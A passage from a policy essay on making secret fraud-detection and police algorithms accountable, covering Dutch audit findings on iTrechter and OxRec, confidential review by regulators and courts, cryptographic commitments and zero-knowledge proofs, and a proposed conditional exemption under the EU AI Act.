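| Purpose | What the office trained the model to predict, and why | Same as the public | Also the internal documents behind that choice | Same as the regulator |
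| Data sources | A list, such as wage and address records | Also her own data | The datasets themselves | The records that affected her |
| Error rates | Overall and for broad groups | Same as the public | Full breakdown, including the frauds it misses | Figures for the groups in dispute |
| Features | Those that people cannot easily change | Also those that she can correct | Full list | Full list, under a protective order |
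| Weights | None | None | All | All, but only for the judge and experts |
| Threshold | The share of claims flagged | Whether the model flagged her | Exact value and the reasons for it | Exact value, under a protective order |

A clear public statement of purpose might have exposed Rotterdam's confusion between honest mistakes and fraud.

Disclosing the features a system uses requires more care. The office can announce that it checks wages against employers' records, but not that it looks for shared phone numbers, because a gang could then buy more phones.

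If the model flags a claimant because her address differs from the one on her tax record, the office can tell her about the mismatch, and she can send her tenancy agreement. If the model flags her because she shares a phone number with two housemates who also claim benefits, the office can ask her to prove her identity in person, which lets her clear herself without learning what caused the flag. If the police are already investigating a gang, the office can delay its notice to the suspects and tell the regulator why.

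The weights and exact threshold stay secret from the public, but the regulator needs them to check that the published figures are true.

### Confidential reviewers and what they have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public bodies and is not a law court, has the best-documented record of such reviews. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it reported that the government algorithms it had audited could be analysed and "were not black boxes". *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported that three of the nine algorithms examined met all the auditor's basic requirements.

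One of the three systems that passed the audit checks whether benefit payments are correct, so a system that looks for wrongful claims can pass an outside review. The Criminality Anticipation System was among the six that failed. Police used it to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but did not check it for bias. The auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

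The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined iTrechter, a police system that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras, in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026). Police write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and iTrechter reports a "hit" when a vehicle on the motorway matches one. Officers decide which hits to follow up, and a single hit is not enough for them to use their police powers.

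The auditors checked how well the police controlled 48 risks and published their conclusions without publishing the profiles. The police controlled most of the risks fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and no profile can stay in use for more than a year.

The review also found that the police had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires. They had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile describes behaviour that is more common in one group. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) reports that, for about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data.

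The motorway team did not record what its hits led to, so the auditors could not tell how many it had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. Even a reviewer with full access cannot calculate an error profile without such records. The auditors also cannot order the police to start keeping them, because their power is to report to parliament.

Inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry found an even more basic fault in OxRec, an algorithm the probation service used to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (DutchNews.nl, 2026) reports that the service had mixed up the formulas for convicted people and suspects since 2018. The algorithm also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, and in most cases it underestimated the risk. The service used its algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year and stopped using them after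 the review. The mix-up lasted about eight years, though someone with access to the formulas could have found it quickly.

Data protection authorities have stronger powers over the police than the Dutch auditors do. EU law gives them access to all the personal data a police force processes and any other information they need, and they can order the force to stop the processing. The European Data Protection Supervisor's findings about Europol's models came from this kind of access. Dutch law also requires an outside audit of police data every four years. The *Auditrapport ADR Douane WPG* (2026) found that the customs service, which the law also covers, had not fully met the law's requirements between 2021 and 2024.

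Banks are already used to confidential review. US banks give examiners or outside validators their test results and, fairly often, their model weights and test data, according to *ZK-SR117* (2026). Under SR 11-7, the guidance behind this practice, banks should check that a model's design is sound, compare its predictions with what happened and monitor it for changes. A bank would therefore find it hard to argue that no outsider can safely see its fraud model. But examiners' findings about individual banks are secret, so there is little public evidence of how well these reviews protect customers from wrongful flags.

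Courts have the most experience with evidence that one side may not see. In some British national-security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents a person's interests in hearings that the person and their own lawyers cannot attend. The special advocate can challenge secret evidence and argue for its release, but after seeing it generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person.

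This is a serious handicap, because the person may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions. It found that Britain had violated the rights of some detainees whose cases rested mainly on secret evidence.

A special advocate could question a benefits office about its weights and threshold in the same way. The claimant would still need to know that the dispute was about, say, her address. The advocate would probably also need help from a data scientist. Cofone and Strandburg point out that reviewers of these systems need to understand both the technology and the field where the operator uses it, a combination that may be hard to find.

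### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Even a regulator that has inspected a model may not know whether the operator used that model on a particular person. A cryptographic commitment can help. It works like a sealed envelope that the operator hands over in advance and can open later:

1. The office puts its complete rule, including the weights and threshold, in a file *m*.
2. It adds a long random number *r* and calculates *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *H* is a public mathematical function that turns any file into a short code.
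3. It publishes *c* before it makes any decisions, and keeps *m* and *r* secret.
4. If someone later challenges a decision, the office gives *m* and *r* to a court, which repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *c*.

If the cryptography is secure, nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the office can't find a different rule that produces the same code. The office therefore can't flag a critic in April and justify it with a rule written in May.

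The court still has to see the rule in this version. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office could attach to each decision a proof that the rule behind *c*, applied to this claimant's data, gave this result. The claimant could check the proof on a computer without learning the rule. If every claimant's proof refers to the same *c*, the office has applied the same rule to all of them.

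Similar methods can show that an office selects claims for checking at random. Before the claims arrive, the office commits to a secret number. It later combines this with a number it cannot control, such as a public lottery result, and uses the combination to select claims. This prevents claimants from predicting the selection and the office from influencing it.

Researchers have applied these ideas to several kinds of secret process. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies commit to their actions on sealed surveillance orders, prove that these actions are consistent, and jointly calculate public statistics. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that nobody can backdate and that the public can audit even when both the data and the rules are secret. *ZK-SR117* suggests that a bank could prove to an examiner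 that a particular model passed particular tests on a particular dataset, without handing over the model or the data. Much of this work is still at the design stage. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) demonstrates an auditing framework on a financial-risk example, but leaves trials in real organisations to future work.

An operator can prove that it applies a rule consistently even if the rule is unfair. Michigan could have proved that its computer averaged everyone's wages in the same way, and the method would still have been wrong. HMRC could have proved that it treated every travel record alike, but not that the passengers had boarded their flights. A bank could choose an easy dataset and prove that its model did well on it. Commitments are useful against an operator that secretly changes its rule or makes exceptions, but someone still has to inspect the rule and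 check the data.

### Protections that reveal nothing

Some of the most useful protections don't require the operator to disclose anything about its model. The simplest is to forbid penalties until a person with the power to reject the flag has reviewed the evidence behind it. The Dutch officials could not do such a review, because they could not see why a parent had a high score. A bank could still hold a suspicious payment immediately, because a short hold does much less harm than a closed account.

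Deadlines should apply to both sides. A claimant might have a month to reply, as HMRC now allows, and the office might then have two weeks to decide or resume payments. If she doesn't reply, the office could try to reach her again, but her silence would not justify a finding of fraud.

Compensation can change which threshold an operator prefers. In the earlier example of one million claims, the office chose the loose threshold because it ignored £980 of harm to each wrongly flagged claimant. If it had to pay each of them that amount, the strict threshold would be the cheapest for the office. If only half of them received the money, the middle threshold would be the cheapest. An independent body should decide who qualifies, because the office would have a financial reason to admit fewer mistakes.

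Published error rates would let voters and journalists compare the harm from wrongful flags with the savings that operators already report. If an exemption lapsed after three years unless lawmakers renewed it, an operator that wanted to keep it would have to produce its error rates and show what the exemption had achieved. Renewal can become a formality, so the law should require new evidence each time. The one-year limit on iTrechter's profiles shows that police can work with expiry dates.

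### Weak reviewers, costs and leaks

Confidential review depends on the reviewer, because nobody else can check the work. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem. They advise paying attention to who funds an audit, because an auditor who relies on an operator for future work may avoid upsetting it. They think expert agencies are best suited to checking private companies, since an agency may be reluctant to criticise another part of the government. The customs audit raises this concern, because the audit service is part of the finance ministry, which also runs customs.

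Police can also influence the rules that reviewers apply. Statewatch reports that police worked on tools for regulating themselves while lobbying privately to weaken the AI Act. This is a good reason to choose reviewers from outside the police and publish their conclusions. However, the Dutch auditors' criticism of the police suggests that reviewers can still be independent.

Lack of money may be a more common problem. The Dutch government had used or tested 433 AI systems by 2024 and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) warns that the councils, auditors and ombudsmen who oversee public AI have limited capacity and expertise. At nine systems per audit, examining all 433 would take 49 audits. Reviewers therefore have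 to start with the systems that can do the most harm. Lawmakers who replace an exemption with confidential review also have to fund the review.

A review can also find a general problem without helping the people it affects. The Dutch auditors reported that at least 867 criminal judgments carried the wrong person's name. These were identity errors, not AI decisions, but they illustrate the problem. Nobody notifies people when they acquire a criminal record, so they may discover the mistake only when they can't travel or get a certificate of good conduct. The auditors recommended telling those affected, but the minister's reply did not address the recommendation. Amnesty International similarly said that secrecy in the childcare-benefits scandal had left parents with "no effective remedies" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Confidential review therefore has to come with notice to those affected and a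 right to challenge the decision.

Small operators can fairly complain about the cost of audits. A yearly audit for €50,000 costs a bank with a million applications five cents per application, but it costs a lender with 5,000 applications €10 each. To estimate a 2% fraud rate to within half a percentage point, the small lender would also need to check nearly 1,900 of its applications at random. It would be better for the company that sells the detector to test it on pooled data from many lenders. Each lender would then need only a smaller check that the results held for its own customers.

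Every additional person who sees a model could leak it, but operators have security problems of their own. The Dutch prosecution service suffered a computer breach in 2025. That July, only 12% of the systems that the justice ministry considered high-risk had passed its security approval process, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer. Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the operator's premises, as the AI Act already provides for some police documents, and by taking away only their conclusions. Even on-site review may be too risky for a few intelligence systems, but a government could still appoint a security-cleared inspector from within the security services.

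### A conditional exemption for fraud detection

Point 5(b) of the AI Act's high-risk list exempts systems that detect financial fraud without asking anything in return. A conditional version could read as follows:

*A system for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the high-risk requirements only while all of these conditions are met:*

1. *The provider has tested the system's accuracy and checked it for bias, and has given the results to the bank's supervisor.*
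2. *The operator measures its error profile every year, using some randomly chosen cases, and publishes the overall rates.*
3. *The provider and operator register the system in a non-public section of the EU database, with a full description of its objective and data.*
4. *Nobody loses a loan, an account or another essential service because of a flag until a person with authority to reject the flag has reviewed the evidence.*
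5. *The operator tells the person what information they can correct, unless this would alert a suspect in a criminal investigation.*
6. *The exemption ends after three years unless the operator shows the supervisor, duty by duty, why it still needs it.*

The bank would still avoid public registration, detailed explanations of its model and any paperwork that duplicates what its supervisor already has. A fraud tool that helped assess someone's creditworthiness would become an ordinary high-risk system if it failed a condition.

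The third condition is based on the police register but requires longer entries. Lawmakers would have to give bank supervisors access to the new section.

The redraft would not cover models that only block payments, because those models are not on the high-risk list. To cover them, lawmakers would have to add payment blocking and account freezing to the list and apply the same conditions.

Honest applicants would benefit most, especially those who could clear themselves by sending one missing document. Banks that already test their models carefully would gain an advantage over competitors that don't. Some fraud victims would also benefit when a random check revealed a type of fraud the model had missed.

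Companies that sell untested detectors would lose business, and small lenders would pay more per customer even if they shared the cost of testing. Supervisors would need more staff, and banks and their customers would probably pay for them. A few fraudsters would learn from a refusal and make a better second attempt, and some victims would lose money. Supervisors could compare that loss with the number of people cleared on review, because the second condition would require banks to collect the figures.
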